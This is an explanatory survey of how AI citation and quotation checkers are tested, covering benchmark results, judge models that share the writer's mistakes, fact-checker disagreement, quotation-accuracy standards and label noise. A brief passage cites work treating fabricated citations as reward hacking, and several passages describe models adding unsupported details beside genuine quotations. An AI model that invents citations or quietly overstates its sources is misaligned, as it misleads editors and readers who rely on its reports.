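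SAFE, which Wei and colleagues at Google DeepMind published in 2024, splits a long answer into individual facts and runs a web search for each. It agreed with human labels on 72% of 16,011 facts. SAFE checks each fact against search results, so it can approve a claim whose own citation doesn't support it. The choice of search tool seems not to matter much. *FactAlign* (2024) describes a version that searched only Wikipedia. That version's counts correlated with SAFE's at 0.93 for supported facts and 0.82 for unsupported facts.

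### Claims with one detail changed

The introduction to *CoVeGAT* (Bader, Arunkumar and colleagues, 2025) describes 500 hand-labelled claim–quotation pairs from news, court opinions, scientific papers and literature, which at first seem an ideal test for quotation checkers. The pairs are meant to include difficulties such as paraphrased quotations, partial attributions and outdated editions. The introduction also reports that even top models miss up to 37% of misattributions.

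The experiment in the same paper used different material. The team took 500 claims from AVeriTeC, a collection of claims that fact-checking organisations had investigated, and made a false copy of each by changing one name, number or date, or by swapping cause and effect. Seven models then labelled each of the 1,000 statements accurate, inaccurate or impossible to determine. The models saw no source text, so the test measured general knowledge more than the ability to judge whether a source supports a claim. The 37% figure does not appear in the results.

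The last column of this table is calculated from the published figures:

| Model | Right | No answer | Right when it answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 82.5% | 10.8% | 92% |
| Mistral 7B | 81.4% | 15.4% | 96% |
| Copilot | 76.4% | 19.1% | 94% |
| GPT-4o | 72.2% | 17.7% | 88% |
| DeepSeek 67B | 69.7% | 30.3% | 100% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 44.3% | 55.7% | 100% |
| Perplexity 70B | 28.2% | 71.7% | nearly 100% |

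In Bader and colleagues' figures, the three most cautious models made almost no mistakes when they did answer. An editor would want that from a checker that can pass hard cases to a person, although Bader and colleagues conclude that decisive models did better.

Those perfect records are hard to believe, since models working from memory should sometimes miss a changed date. The labels are also doubtful, because AVeriTeC includes many claims that fact-checkers found false, yet Bader and colleagues count all 500 original claims as accurate.

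The team also tried a simpler program that compares numerical summaries of two texts' meanings, and it got 482 of 500 items right. Every error they describe is a false claim that the program accepted, such as one with "42 million" changed to "41 million." All 500 items may therefore have been false. If so, a program that rejected everything would have scored 100%. None of these results helps much in estimating how well models check quotations.

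### Right answers with the wrong evidence

Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) built *CiteVQA*, a test in which a model has to answer a question and show where the answer comes from. It has 1,897 questions about 711 PDFs in English and Chinese, which average 41 pages. The models see images of the pages and must draw a box around each piece of evidence.

An automated process created the questions and the reference labels. One model collected the evidence and another wrote a question about it. The process then hid each piece of evidence in turn and counted it as crucial if a strong model could no longer answer the question.

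A response passes the strict test if a judge gives the answer at least 4 out of 5 and the evidence is also good enough. The evidence passes if the judge gives it at least 4 out of 5 for relevance, or if the boxes find at least 60% of the crucial pieces. These are the results for six of the 20 models:

| Model | Average answer score (out of 100) | Answer and evidence both pass |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 86.1 | 76.0% |
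| Gemini 3 Flash | 84.5 | 65.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 87.1 | 59.0% |
| Seed2.0-Pro | 81.3 | 44.1% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 72.3 | 22.5% |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 85.9 | 17.5% |

GPT-5.4 gave the best answers but ranked third when evidence was also scored. Qwen3.6-Plus answered almost as well as Gemini 3.1 Pro but passed the strict test less than a quarter as often. Qwen's citations often pointed to the wrong part of the document.

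A follow-up, *Evidence Attribution in Visual Document Understanding without Coordinates or Region Labels* (2026), defines a direct measure of the fraction of correct answers that fail to cite appropriate evidence. Subtracting one column from the other does not give this fraction, because the answer column is an average score.

Ma and colleagues found that citing the wrong page or the wrong part of a page caused 35% to 52% of failures, while imprecisely drawn boxes caused only 1% to 5%. Wrong answers caused the rest, roughly half.

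The ranking may favour Gemini somewhat. Ma and colleagues used a Gemini Flash model to collect the evidence, so similar models may tend to choose the same passages. Human experts checked a sample of the questions, but that would not show whether another passage was equally good. The relevance score is meant to give credit for such alternatives.

### Exact quotations that prove too little

The closest test to quotation checking comes from medicine. *Verifiable by Construction* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models on 222 questions about heart disease and diabetes, which a model had written from four American clinical guidelines. Each model received the same relevant sections of the guidelines and had to follow every clinical claim with a short, exact quotation from them.

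The researchers scored three things separately:

- Coverage: whether the claim comes with a quotation.
- Accuracy: whether the quotation appears in the cited section, allowing for small formatting differences and a marked omission.
- Sufficiency: whether the accurate quotations prove every point of the claim without any help from the rest of the document.

A program checked accuracy by matching the text, and a judge model checked sufficiency. Every figure in this table is a share of all the claims a model made.

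| Model | Has a quotation | Has an accurate quotation | Quotations prove the whole claim | After a search for missing evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 100% | 99% | 78% | 93% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 98% | 76% | 93% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 100% | 100% | 74% | 92% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 98% | 98% | 37% | 85% |
| Kimi K3 | 98% | 98% | 33% | 88% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 75% | 57% | 25% | 39% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 50% | 36% | 13% | 29% |

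Most models now quote accurately when given the text, even without software such as GopherCite's that forces an exact match. But their quotations often support only part of the claim. Claude Opus 5, for example, wrote that a patient should hear about taking low-dose aspirin "from 12 weeks' gestation" to reduce the risk of preeclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy. The passage it quoted as evidence confirmed the aspirin, the dose and the purpose, but did not mention 12 weeks.

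Additions like this one made up most of the shortfall. Less often, a model changed "should" to "must," extended advice for diabetic patients to everyone, or presented an association as a cause. Such changes can make a cautious speaker seem reckless, and they are easier to believe when they appear beside a genuine quotation.

For the last column, the judge searched the sections that the model had read for the missing evidence, which raised Claude Opus 5's score from 37% to 85%. Most of the details that its quotations left unproved were therefore in the guidelines, and the model had quoted too little. That is much less serious than inventing a detail, but a doctor who reads only the quotation can't tell whether the model invented it.

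The differences between models partly reflect their style and instructions. Claude Opus 5 writes longer sentences than GPT-5.4, so each of its quotations has to support more, but it also scored lower on sentences of similar length. Most models improved when the prompt explicitly required the quotations to support every point. Some weaker models lost marks because they put quotations in the wrong place.

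Two of the researchers checked the judge by labelling 70 cases without seeing its verdicts. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for the agreement expected by chance and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa was 0.86 between the judge and one researcher, 0.81 between the judge and the other, and 0.85 between the two researchers. On this narrow question, the judge agreed with the researchers about as well as they agreed with each other.

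### What splitting removes

A support score also depends on how finely a program splits the text. Zhang and colleagues treated the aspirin sentence as one claim, so it failed. A program could instead split it into claims about the advice to take aspirin, its purpose and the starting date. The same quotation would then support two of the three claims, raising citation recall from 0% to 67%.

Finer splitting can also remove the qualifiers that made a sentence true. For example, a program might reduce "The minister said the ferry would stop running if it failed its safety test" to "The ferry will stop running." Without the condition, the judge would check a prediction that nobody made.

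The program has also dropped "the minister said," which matters even more when checking quotations. The judge will look for evidence about the ferry when it should be checking what the minister said, because a report of a false statement can still be accurate.

*Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (2025) gives an example in which a claim about John Smith's support for government regulations has lost its context. A fact-checking system might find that Smith opposed regulations in another field, such as healthcare, and wrongly reject the claim. The missing context might go unnoticed beforehand. The paper proposes restoring the context, checking the claim again and seeing whether the verdict changes.

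Other researchers try to prevent the problem. The prompt in *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) lets the splitting model answer that a sentence cannot stand alone. *DecMetrics* (2025) filters out material that nobody can verify, such as hypothetical examples. *The Warrant Gap* (2026) splits the claim to find evidence but scores that evidence against the full original claim. For quotations, it is probably safest to keep the speaker, the words and any condition together as one claim.

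### Accurate words that mislead

Careful splitting does not solve the problem of out-of-context quotations. Suppose a health minister, Dana Cole, says this in a speech:

> Suppose the survey finds cracks in the main beam. We close the hospital. There is no other choice. But the survey came back this morning, and the beam is sound.

A website then reports that Cole said of the hospital, "We close the hospital. There is no other choice." The website names the right speaker and quotes two consecutive sentences exactly, but readers will still think that she is closing a hospital she has just said is safe.

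The splitting step produces one claim, that Cole said these words, and loses nothing. Text matching finds both sentences in the transcript. The pairing step then gives the judge only those two sentences as the cited passage, and the judge correctly answers that they support the claim. Citation recall and precision are both 100%.

The pipeline misses the problem at the pairing step, which discards the sentences around the quote. But giving the judge a longer passage is not enough if it still checks only whether Cole said these words, because even the full speech shows that she did. The verifier also has to write down what a reader would infer from the quote, that Cole plans to close the hospital, and check that against the speech, which contradicts it.

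Real systems can quote a source exactly but out of context. *The Extractive-Abstractive Spectrum* (2024) includes an answer about Indian law that quoted a web page word for word, "Right to property is legal right but not a Fundamental Right." On the page, that sentence was one of the statements in a multiple-choice question, not an assertion of fact. Quoting out of context was the only type of citation failure found in that study's directly quoted answers.

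Song, Song and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting Contextomized Quotes in News Headlines by Contrastive Learning*, call a headline quotation "contextomized" if it changes the speaker's intention. They trained a program to detect headline quotations whose meaning matches nothing in the body of the article. The program might catch the Cole headline if the article reported the whole passage, but not if the article repeated the same cut.

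Models don't reliably make such comparisons, even when given the full text. *What's Left Unsaid?* (2026) tested open-source models on news previews that mislead by omission and found that the models often failed to compare the preview with the full article. *The Warrant Gap* uses the label "undercutter" for a passage that seems to support a claim until it is read in context, but its method does not solve the problem. The relevant context can also be far from the passage. To assess the BBC's *Panorama* clip, a judge would have needed most of the speech.

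### When the judge shares the writer's mistakes

A judge model may accept a bad inference because it would have made the same one. If the writer model infers that a leader who fell out of favour must be a traitor, a similar judge may make the same inference from the source and approve the claim.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often models make the same mistakes. In one dataset, 71 models answered multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% by chance. The overlap was greater between models from the same company, and between more accurate models even when they came from different companies.

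When the models acted as judges, each gave weaker models higher scores than they deserved, especially models from its own company, because it marked a wrong answer as correct whenever it had made the same mistake. Each also underrated models better than itself. Using a judge from another company should therefore help, but it doesn't make the second opinion independent.

Researchers often use the same model as judge and writer in their own tests. In *Automatic Evaluation of Attribution by Large Language Models* (2023), GPT-4 was about 85% accurate at judging citations from Microsoft's New Bing, which also ran on GPT-4. The team warned that this might have skewed the result. Zhang and colleagues used DeepSeek V4 Flash as their judge and also tested it as a writer. They tried two other judges and saw no sign that DeepSeek favoured its own answers, although one of the two agreed with DeepSeek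 noticeably less (a kappa of 0.65).

Leung, Lumer and colleagues (2026) at the consulting firm PwC compared eight judges in *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?* They generated a long report on 25 topics and altered about 60% of its claims. One altered claim described a Taylor series, from calculus, as a finite sum, although the cited textbook describes it as infinite. The judges then assessed 624 pairs of claims and citations.

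The judges' F1 scores for deciding whether the source supported the claim ranged from 0.65 to 0.75. F1 combines precision and recall and has a maximum of 1. The differences were too small to identify a best judge. Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest score, but it cost about 23 times as much per verdict as GPT-5-mini, which scored 0.71.

Six models proposed the reference labels, and a person reviewed them all. In the 115 cases where the models disagreed about support, each matched the reviewer's final answer only 43% to 67% of the time. Mistakes shared by all six would be among the cases where they agreed, which a reviewer has the least reason to question. Detecting those mistakes requires someone to label a sample without seeing the models' labels.

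### From benchmark scores to live use

Most of these tests supply the passage, so the models don't have to find it, which is the hardest part of the job. *GhostCite* (2026) tested whether 13 models with web search could tell if each of 100 references was valid. Half were, but the models averaged only 38% accuracy, worse than guessing. ERNIE scored highest, at 56%. It rejected all 50 invalid references, but also 44 of the 50 valid ones.

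AI research tools may support their claims less accurately when they do more research. Leung and colleagues cite an earlier study by Onweller and colleagues in which the accuracy of factual support fell by about 42% as the number of searches and other tool calls rose from 2 to 150.

A checker can also fail when the data changes. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) describes an automatic citation checker that agreed with human labels on only 46% of a sample. It could not distinguish a work that doesn't exist from one missing from its databases. The researchers therefore sent every citation the checker could not confirm to a second model with web search. They did not review the citations the checker had marked as real. This shortcut had worked on earlier data but failed on the new data.

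The mix of cases is artificial too. Half the claims in AttributionBench are supported, compared with only 18% in the PwC test. At a careful newspaper, where far fewer claims are unsupported, a judge that does well on either test could still raise mostly false alarms. The errors that researchers insert may also be easier to spot than the ones that models and journalists make naturally.

Finally, these tests usually assume that the cited source is sound. *CryptoAnalystBench* (Eswaran, Golev and colleagues, 2026) treats the soundness of the source as a separate requirement. A system should cite a source for each claim, the source should support the claim, and when several sources conflict, the cited one should be the right one to rely on. Zhang and colleagues warn that an outdated clinical guideline can fully support a claim.

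The false Poilievre quotation would have passed a check against the New York Times article that printed it, unless the verifier also checked whether the article quoted him accurately.

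## Where human fact-checkers disagree

Almost every accuracy figure for a verifier measures how often it agrees with people. SAFE, for example, matched human labels on 72% of facts. The other 28% could include SAFE's mistakes, the annotators' mistakes and cases on which careful people differ, and the percentage doesn't show how many there are of each. If two good fact-checkers agree on 85% of a set of quotations, a verifier that agrees with one of them on 85% may be as good as the other checker. A verifier that scores 99% might only have learned that one checker's habits.

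### Agreement beyond chance

Two people who accept nearly everything will agree most of the time, even if neither reads carefully. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. Let *p*ₒ be the share of items on which two checkers agree, and *p*ₑ the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each of them uses each label. Then

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

Suppose two checkers label the same 100 quotations:

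| | B: accurate | B: altered | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: accurate | 85 | 5 | 90 |
| A: altered | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| Total | 90 | 10 | 100 |

Two checkers agree on 90 of 100 quotations, and each calls 90 accurate and 10 altered. By chance, both would answer "accurate" 81% of the time (0.9 × 0.9) and "altered" 1% of the time (0.1 × 0.1), so expected chance agreement (*p*ₑ) is 82% and kappa is (0.90 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82), or 0.44. The low kappa reflects their disagreement over which quotations were altered. At least one checker calls 15 of the quotations altered, but both do so for only five.

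If each checker instead calls 50 of the quotations altered and they still disagree on ten, chance agreement drops to 50% and kappa rises to 0.80. Kappa therefore depends on the mix of material as well as on the checkers, so comparing kappas from different datasets is risky. Fleiss' kappa measures agreement among more than two people. Krippendorff's alpha does too, and it also handles missing labels and ordered scales. Both are read like Cohen's kappa.

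### Professionals rating the same claims

Chloe Lim (2018) compared how two American fact-checkers, PolitiFact and The Washington Post's Fact Checker, rated statements by candidates in the 2016 presidential election. *"Fact-checking" fact checkers* (Lee, Xiong and colleagues, 2023) reports that the two fact-checkers agreed on obvious truths and falsehoods but less often on statements in the ambiguous middle of the scale, and that 10% of the statements had been checked by both. Wikipedia's *Fact checking* describes Lim's sample as 1,178 checks by PolitiFact and 325 by the Post, with 77 in common. Those 77 are 7% of PolitiFact's checks and 24% of the Post's. A preliminary version of the study revived an old argument about rating scales in 2017, when the journalism institute Poynter described assigning a rating as "an editorial, not a scientific, method."

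Lee and colleagues reached a much more cheerful conclusion. They collected 22,349 fact-checks that Snopes and PolitiFact had published between January 2016 and August 2022. A program compared the wording of the claims, giving rare words more weight, and found a PolitiFact match for 749 of Snopes's claims. The two organisations gave 521 of these (70%) the same rating. The researchers then read the other 228 to find out why the ratings differed:

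| Reason for the different ratings | Claims |
|---|---|
| The organisations use different sets of ratings | 98 |
| They focused on different parts of the claim | 59 |
| The claims were similar but not the same | 57 |
| Snopes found the claim unproven and PolitiFact rejected it | 13 |
| The verdicts conflicted | 1 |

The single conflict was over the meaning of a quotation whose wording nobody disputed. In a 2014 column, the politician Ben Carson wrote that "Anyone caught involved in voter fraud should be immediately deported" and lose their citizenship. Snopes took "anyone" to mean immigrants and rated the claim Mostly True. PolitiFact argued that the word could cover any American and rated it Mostly False.

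The count of one conflict in 749 claims excludes 227 other differences that were treated as explained, but even an explained difference can change which rating is used as the correct answer. For example, Snopes gave a rating of False to a claim that members of Congress had voted themselves a 21% pay raise, while PolitiFact chose Mostly False because members' office budgets had gone up. If the 57 mismatched claims are left out and the 98 differences in rating systems are counted as agreement, 73 of the remaining 692 claims (11%) still received different ratings. A verifier's score could therefore depend on whose ratings the testers used.

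Markowitz, Levine and colleagues (2023), in *Cross-checking journalistic fact-checkers*, compared the same two fact-checkers as Lim. They took 513 statements from Donald Trump's first presidency that PolitiFact had rated half true or worse, and found 77% of them in the Post's database of his false and misleading claims. For the 109 statements with ratings on both scales, the correlation was only 0.45. The two nearly always agreed about statements in PolitiFact's worst category, "pants on fire," but the Post's ratings of statements PolitiFact called half true looked randomly spread. For example, the Post gave its worst rating to Trump's claim to have won environmental awards, but PolitiFact called it half true because he had once received an award for donating land.

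Markowitz and colleagues also report nearly complete agreement on whether statements were true or false. Much of that agreement was unavoidable, because the Post's database contained only false and misleading statements, so nothing that PolitiFact rated false could be listed there as true. A better test used 64 statements that PolitiFact had rated true or mostly true, only one of which appeared in the Post's database. This is still weak evidence of agreement, because the search required matching wording and the database also lacked nearly a quarter of the statements that PolitiFact had faulted.

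These studies conflict less than they appear to. Lim looked at candidates' statements, which are often ambiguous, and compared ratings on graded scales. Lee and colleagues included Snopes, which checks many rumours that are plainly true or false, and disregarded differences caused by the rating scales. Their automatic matching also paired some claims that were not the same, such as one that five people died in the Capitol riot and another that only one did. All these comparisons leave out claims that only one organisation checked. Professionals seem to agree well about clear falsehoods but poorly about how misleading a statement is, which makes it hard to score a verifier on out-of-context quotations.

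### Annotators and AI judges

Benchmark builders usually hire annotators and give them common instructions, which removes some of these differences. For *FEVER* (2018), a large set of claims to check against Wikipedia, five annotators each labelled the same 7,506 claims, and their agreement was 0.68 (Fleiss' kappa). The researchers reviewed 227 examples and judged 91.2% of them correct. When experts searched all of Wikipedia without a time limit, the ordinary annotators' evidence was found to be 95% precise, but it included only 72% of what the experts found. People who label an item "not enough information" may have stopped looking too early.

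For *AVeriTeC* (2023), the collection from which Bader and colleagues took their claims, a second group of annotators repeated the work on 100 claims, including the search for evidence. Agreement was 0.50 by Fleiss' kappa and 0.62 by a free-marginal version, which the researchers preferred. Most AVeriTeC claims are false, so annotators who mostly answer "refuted" will often agree by chance, and Fleiss' kappa deducts for that. The free-marginal version assumes that a guesser would use all four labels equally often. Working backwards from the two figures gives raw agreement of about 71%, with chance agreement of about 43% under Fleiss' kappa and 25% under the free-marginal version.

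Even experts can disagree more than this. In *NewsBench* (2026), a test of AI news reporting, experts judged whether claims were true, and their agreement had a Krippendorff's alpha of only 0.39. Their written reasons showed that most disagreements were about how strictly to apply the standard. For example, one claim said that "most states openly say" the UN Security Council has a serious legitimacy problem. Two experts could read the same evidence and disagree about whether it covered "most" states.

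Senior fact-checkers then reviewed more than 200 claims that an AI judge had called false and the experts had called true. The experts' original labels made all of these flags mistakes by the judge, but in 60% of cases the judge was right or the claim was identifiably ambiguous. One claim was that "all restrictions" on Iran's missile programme had expired, when some remained. The experts may have accepted the gist while the judge took "all" literally.

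People can even disagree about what verdict a checker has given. For *Fact-check?* (2026), two people and Claude sorted 100 replies to requests for fact-checks into true, false, mixed and declined. All three chose the same category for only 66. Claude put one reply under "declined," while one person put seven there and the other six. Any count of how often a chatbot is right depends on this sorting, because each verdict has to be identified before it can be compared with the facts.

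### How exact a quotation has to be

Checking a quotation should be easier than checking a claim about "most states," because the checker can compare two texts. But the checker still needs a rule for how much the texts may differ.

In August 2012, Mitt Romney, then running for president, told an audience in Des Moines, "We must restore, and I will restore, work into welfare." Mark Liberman, in Language Log's *Approximate quotations* (2012), compared the recording with four news reports:

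| Outlet | Printed quotation |
|---|---|
| USA Today | "We must restore, and I will restore, work for welfare!" |
| Washington Post | "We must restore it, and I will restore work in welfare." |
| ABC News | "We must restore work in welfare." |
| NY Daily News | "I will restore work to welfare" |

None of the four versions uses his exact words, but all of them convey his promise. An annotator who requires exact wording would label all four altered, while one who checks whether the meaning is preserved would probably accept them. A verifier that passed all four would score 0% against the first annotator and 100% against the second.

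The strictness of the rule also affects the base rate of altered quotations. Adrienne Lehrer, a linguist at the University of Arizona, checked quotations from the 1984 presidential debates against recordings. According to the Deseret News, 40% of those in national publications were not verbatim. All of these count as altered under a strict rule, but the share would be much lower under a looser one if most of the changes were as small as those to Romney's sentence.

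Many newsrooms have strict rules about changing quotations. The Associated Press requires quotations to be "accurate, and precise." Its stylebook forbids correcting even minor grammar, according to the Canadian Journalism Foundation's *Cleaning quotes*, although reporters may use an ellipsis to remove a casual slip of the tongue if they are extremely careful. The article's writer, a former Newfoundland correspondent for the Canadian Press, had trouble applying any rule fairly, since a reporter who tidies up a premier's rambling sentence seems to have no good reason not to do the same for a fisherman.

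Other newsrooms have left more room for judgment. Indiana University Media School's *How much tampering with quotations can journalists ethically do?* describes a rule at The Philadelphia Inquirer that allowed minor grammar fixes when the original wording would confuse readers or make the speaker look foolish. An Inquirer reporter complained that colleagues used the rule to alter many quotations. David Hayes, a Toronto freelancer, goes further. He told the American Journalism Review that he might build a five-sentence quotation from two sentences spoken in a car and three spoken in an office. He considers the result true because the meaning is accurate. Another journalist in the same article called quotation marks "sacred."

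An ellipsis shows that something is missing but not how much. One blog's quotation from the Des Moines speech had two, which replaced 466 and 152 words. *Handle Quotations with Care*, a standards memo from the American broadcaster PBS, distinguishes condensing a statement from creating one that the speaker never made. It advises producers not to break up the subject, verb and object of a sentence or replace them with parts from elsewhere in an interview. A program with the full transcript could check that rule quite well, but it would have more trouble deciding whether the omitted 466 words mattered.

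People also disagree about paraphrases printed inside quotation marks. When Maureen Dowd of The New York Times published one in 2013, politicians complained and Twitter users ridiculed her, but Language Log's *Journalistic quotation accuracy* argued that every newspaper in the country does the same a dozen times a day.

When a quotation has been translated, like Moltke's line about plans, checkers can only judge whether the English is a fair translation, and two people who read the original may disagree. News Literacy Matters' *Should a journalist use direct quotations with someone whose English is poor* (2019) says reporters must at least tell readers that a quotation is translated.

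A word-for-word quotation can still be false if the speaker was being ironic. Suppose a coach whose team has lost 6–0 says, "Well, that went brilliantly." A checker working from the transcript will confirm that she said it. Another who listens to the recording may decide that the headline "Coach: match 'went brilliantly'" misrepresents her. A third may think that any reader who knows the score will get the joke.

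### Masson v. New Yorker

In *Masson v. New Yorker Magazine, Inc.* (1991), the US Supreme Court had to decide whether to judge quotations by their exact words or their meaning. Jeffrey Masson, a psychoanalyst dismissed from the Sigmund Freud Archives, had sued the writer Janet Malcolm for libel over her article about him. She had recorded more than 40 hours of interviews, but six disputed passages did not match the tapes. Malcolm said she had also taken notes during unrecorded conversations, which Masson denied.

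As a public figure, Masson had to prove that Malcolm published a defamatory falsehood knowingly or recklessly. His lawyers argued that any deliberate change to a quotation beyond grammar or syntax was a knowing falsehood. The Court disagreed, holding that a deliberate change counts as a knowing falsehood only if it materially alters the meaning. It reasoned that reporters working from notes always reconstruct speech to some extent, and that the only workable way to distinguish cleaning up a quotation from other changes is to ask what a reasonable reader would understand.

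The Court also rejected the appeals court's broader protection for altered quotations that were a "rational interpretation" of what the speaker said, because readers take quotation marks to mean that the writer is not interpreting. The justices then compared each passage with the tapes. "Yes" in this table means a jury could find a material difference.

| What Malcolm printed | Closest match on the tapes | Material? |
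|---|---|---|
| Colleagues saw him as an "intellectual gigolo" | They thought him "much too junior" to be seen with | Yes |
| Freud's house would be "a place of sex, women, fun" | Talk of "great parties" there, and of its "priceless" library | Yes, but "a closer question" |
| He took a new middle name because "it sounded better" | He "just liked it" | No |
| Of an insulting remark in a lecture: "I don't know why I put it in" | He put it in because he believed it | Yes |
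| He would be called "the greatest analyst who ever lived" | He held a position no other analyst held | Yes |
| Asked to do "the honorable thing" and keep silent: "he had the wrong man" | The same reply, to a plea that also hinted he might get his job back | Yes |

The last passage would be the hardest for a text-matching program to check, because the reply was genuine and Malcolm had changed its meaning by cutting part of what came before it.

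Justice White, joined by Justice Scalia, would have let a jury consider all six passages. At that stage the Court had to assume Malcolm knew that Masson had not said these words, and White thought that was enough to show a knowing falsehood. Under the majority's rule, White wrote, "the reporter may lie a little, but not too much." His answer to the problem of imperfect notes was that a writer who isn't sure of the words can leave out the quotation marks.

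The trial judge and two of the three appeals judges thought none of the six passages should go to a jury, seven Supreme Court justices thought five should, and two thought all six should. After two further trials, a jury found some of the statements false and one defamatory, but found that Malcolm had not been reckless enough to be liable for libel, according to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *Masson v. New Yorker Magazine*.

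Libel law compensates people for damaged reputations, so it can ignore a harmless misquotation, but newspapers also need readers to trust their quotation marks. In 1989, after the appeals court sided with Malcolm, the Los Angeles Times article *Wide Respect for Sanctity of the Spoken Word* quoted an editor at The Washington Post as saying "you do not change quotes and you certainly do not make up quotes." "It sounded better" is an altered quotation by that rule, but it is not legally false under *Masson*. Benchmark builders have to tell annotators which rule to use, or the labels will mix the two.

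### What faulty labels do to a score

Some labels are plain mistakes. Suppose there are two possible answers, a verifier is right with probability *a*, and a share *e* of the reference labels is wrong. If the two kinds of error are independent, the verifier's measured accuracy is

*a*(1 − *e*) + (1 − *a*)*e*

A verifier that is 95% right, scored against labels of which 8% are wrong, would score 0.95 × 0.92 + 0.05 × 0.08, or 87.8%. The first term covers items where the verifier and the label are both right. The second covers items where both are wrong, which count as matches because there is only one wrong answer. A perfect verifier would score 92%. An 8% error rate is realistic, given that *FEVER* found problems in 8.8% of the examples reviewed, although FEVER has three labels and some of those problems concerned the evidence.

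Labeling errors distort accuracy less than they distort other measures, such as recall. The careful publication described earlier has 300 false quotations among 10,000. If 8% of its labels are wrong at random, annotators will correctly label 276 of the false quotations but will also label 776 true ones false. A perfect verifier would flag only the 300 false ones, so its measured recall would be 276 out of 1,052, or 26%. When false quotations are rare, even a small share of wrong labels can make an excellent verifier appear to miss most of them.

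In practice, errors are often not independent. If *s* is the share of items on which the verifier and the label are both wrong, measured accuracy is

*a* − *e* + 2*s*

For the verifier that is 95% right, the score can range from 87%, if it never repeats a mistake in the labels, to 97%, if all its mistakes are also in the labels. The score exceeds the true accuracy whenever the verifier repeats more than half of the labels' mistakes. A verifier that repeated all of them and made no others would be 92% right but score 100%, while a perfect verifier would score 92%. A verifier could easily make the same mistakes as the labels on misattributed sayings that every quotation website repeats.

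A second model used as the answer key may share the first model's errors. In *Fact-check?*, Perplexity confirmed 84% of the "true" verdicts and 80% of the "false" ones from Grok, the chatbot on X, among the posts Perplexity could resolve. In an earlier study by Renault and colleagues, professional fact-checkers agreed with Grok on only 57.9% of posts. The two studies used different posts and categories, so shared errors may not explain the whole gap, but *Fact-check?* warns that they would inflate its own figures.

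Models can also disagree badly with each other. *The Wisdom of the Loudest* (2026) used two automatic verifiers to check 2,000 claims from Reddit's AI search tool. One found 28.8% of the claims unsupported and the other 11.0%, but only 8.7% were flagged by both. The researchers did not treat either verifier's results as ground truth.

As verifiers improve, a growing share of their apparent errors are actually errors in the labels. *DeepFact* (2026) examined 29 cases in which its verifier disagreed with SciFact, a benchmark of scientific claims. In 12, the supplied abstract did not justify the benchmark's label. Experts judged the other 17 without knowing which answer came from the verifier and which from the benchmark. They sided with the verifier in four, could not settle seven, and sided with the benchmark in six, so only six of the 29 disagreements were clearly the verifier's errors.

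*NewsBench* and *DeepFact* rechecked only the cases where the verifier disagreed with the human label. This makes a verifier look better, because every corrected label raises its score. Mistakes that the verifier and the human fact-checkers share stay hidden, as in the PwC test, unless someone also rechecks a sample of the cases where they agree.

### Better answer keys

Collecting several labels for each item can reduce these errors. If three annotators each make mistakes 8% of the time, independently, a majority vote will be wrong only 1.8% of the time, and the verifier that is 95% right will score 93.4% instead of 87.8%. But this triples the cost of labeling, and it doesn't help much if all three annotators look up the quotation on the same website. Voting also can't settle a disagreement about standards. If two annotators accept tidied grammar and the third follows the Associated Press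 in rejecting it, the majority label only reflects which standard most of the annotators used.

Publishing reasons is probably more useful. Lee and colleagues could explain 227 differences because Snopes and PolitiFact publish their reasoning with their ratings. For quotations, annotators could label existence, speaker, occasion, wording and meaning separately, and link to the record they used. A researcher who finds an earlier source could then correct one label without redoing the rest. Researchers could also report a test's scores under both the strict and the loose rule for wording. This takes more of the annotators' time, but far less than relabelling everything when somebody questions the rule.

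Testers can also score a verifier against the full spread of checkers' judgments. If a share *q* of checkers accept a quotation and the verifier gives a probability *p* that it is fair, the penalty could be (*p* − *q*)². When three of five checkers accept it, the penalty is 0 for an answer of 60%, 0.16 for 100% and 0.36 for 0%. This scoring favors verifiers that report when a case is contested. Professional fact-checkers disagree enough for this to matter. Allen, Arechar and colleagues (2021) found in *Scaling up fact-checking using the wisdom of crowds* that small groups of laypeople matched the professionals' ratings about as well as the professionals matched one another's.

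Scoring a verifier against the spread of human checkers' verdicts suits disputes about meaning, but it would be a mistake for questions that a document can settle. Even if four out of five checkers credit Churchill with the joke about prepositions, a verifier should not lose points for disagreeing on the evidence of the 1942 magazine. For Malcolm's "sex, women, fun" passage, which the Supreme Court found to be a close question, a verifier that showed the tape's wording and predicted that checkers would split would be more useful to an editor than one that confidently picked a side.

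## Combining AI and human fact-checkers

A newsroom with an AI verifier and a few human checkers has to decide which cases the people should handle and how much of the AI's work they should see. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) tested both choices at Google DeepMind. According to the talk *Scalable Oversight*, the AI was better than the ordinary raters but worse than expert fact-checkers, a "sandwich" set-up like that of Bowman and colleagues.

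The test used 1,918 sentences from answers that Gemini, then called Bard, gave to real users in late 2023 and early 2024. Three trained fact-checkers labelled each sentence accurate or inaccurate, and the majority label became the reference.

The AI rater was a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro that the team had trained on fact-checks written by people. It worked in five steps:

1. Split the sentence into separate factual claims.
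2. Search the web for evidence for and against each claim.
3. Select short quotations from the results as evidence. Software checked that each one was word for word.
4. Explain, claim by claim, what the evidence shows.
5. Give a verdict on each claim and on the sentence, which is accurate only if every claim is.

The team ran this procedure 50 times per sentence and discarded the runs with formatting errors, which left 33 on average. They took the most common verdict as the AI's answer and the share of runs that gave it as the AI's confidence. If 20 of 33 runs return "accurate" and 13 return "inaccurate," the answer is "accurate" with a confidence of 61%.

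### Routing by confidence

Routing by confidence means accepting the AI's answer when its confidence is above a threshold and sending the rest to people. Jain and colleagues set the threshold at 62%, so the sentence in the example would go to people. If one more run had agreed with the majority, the AI's answer would have been accepted.

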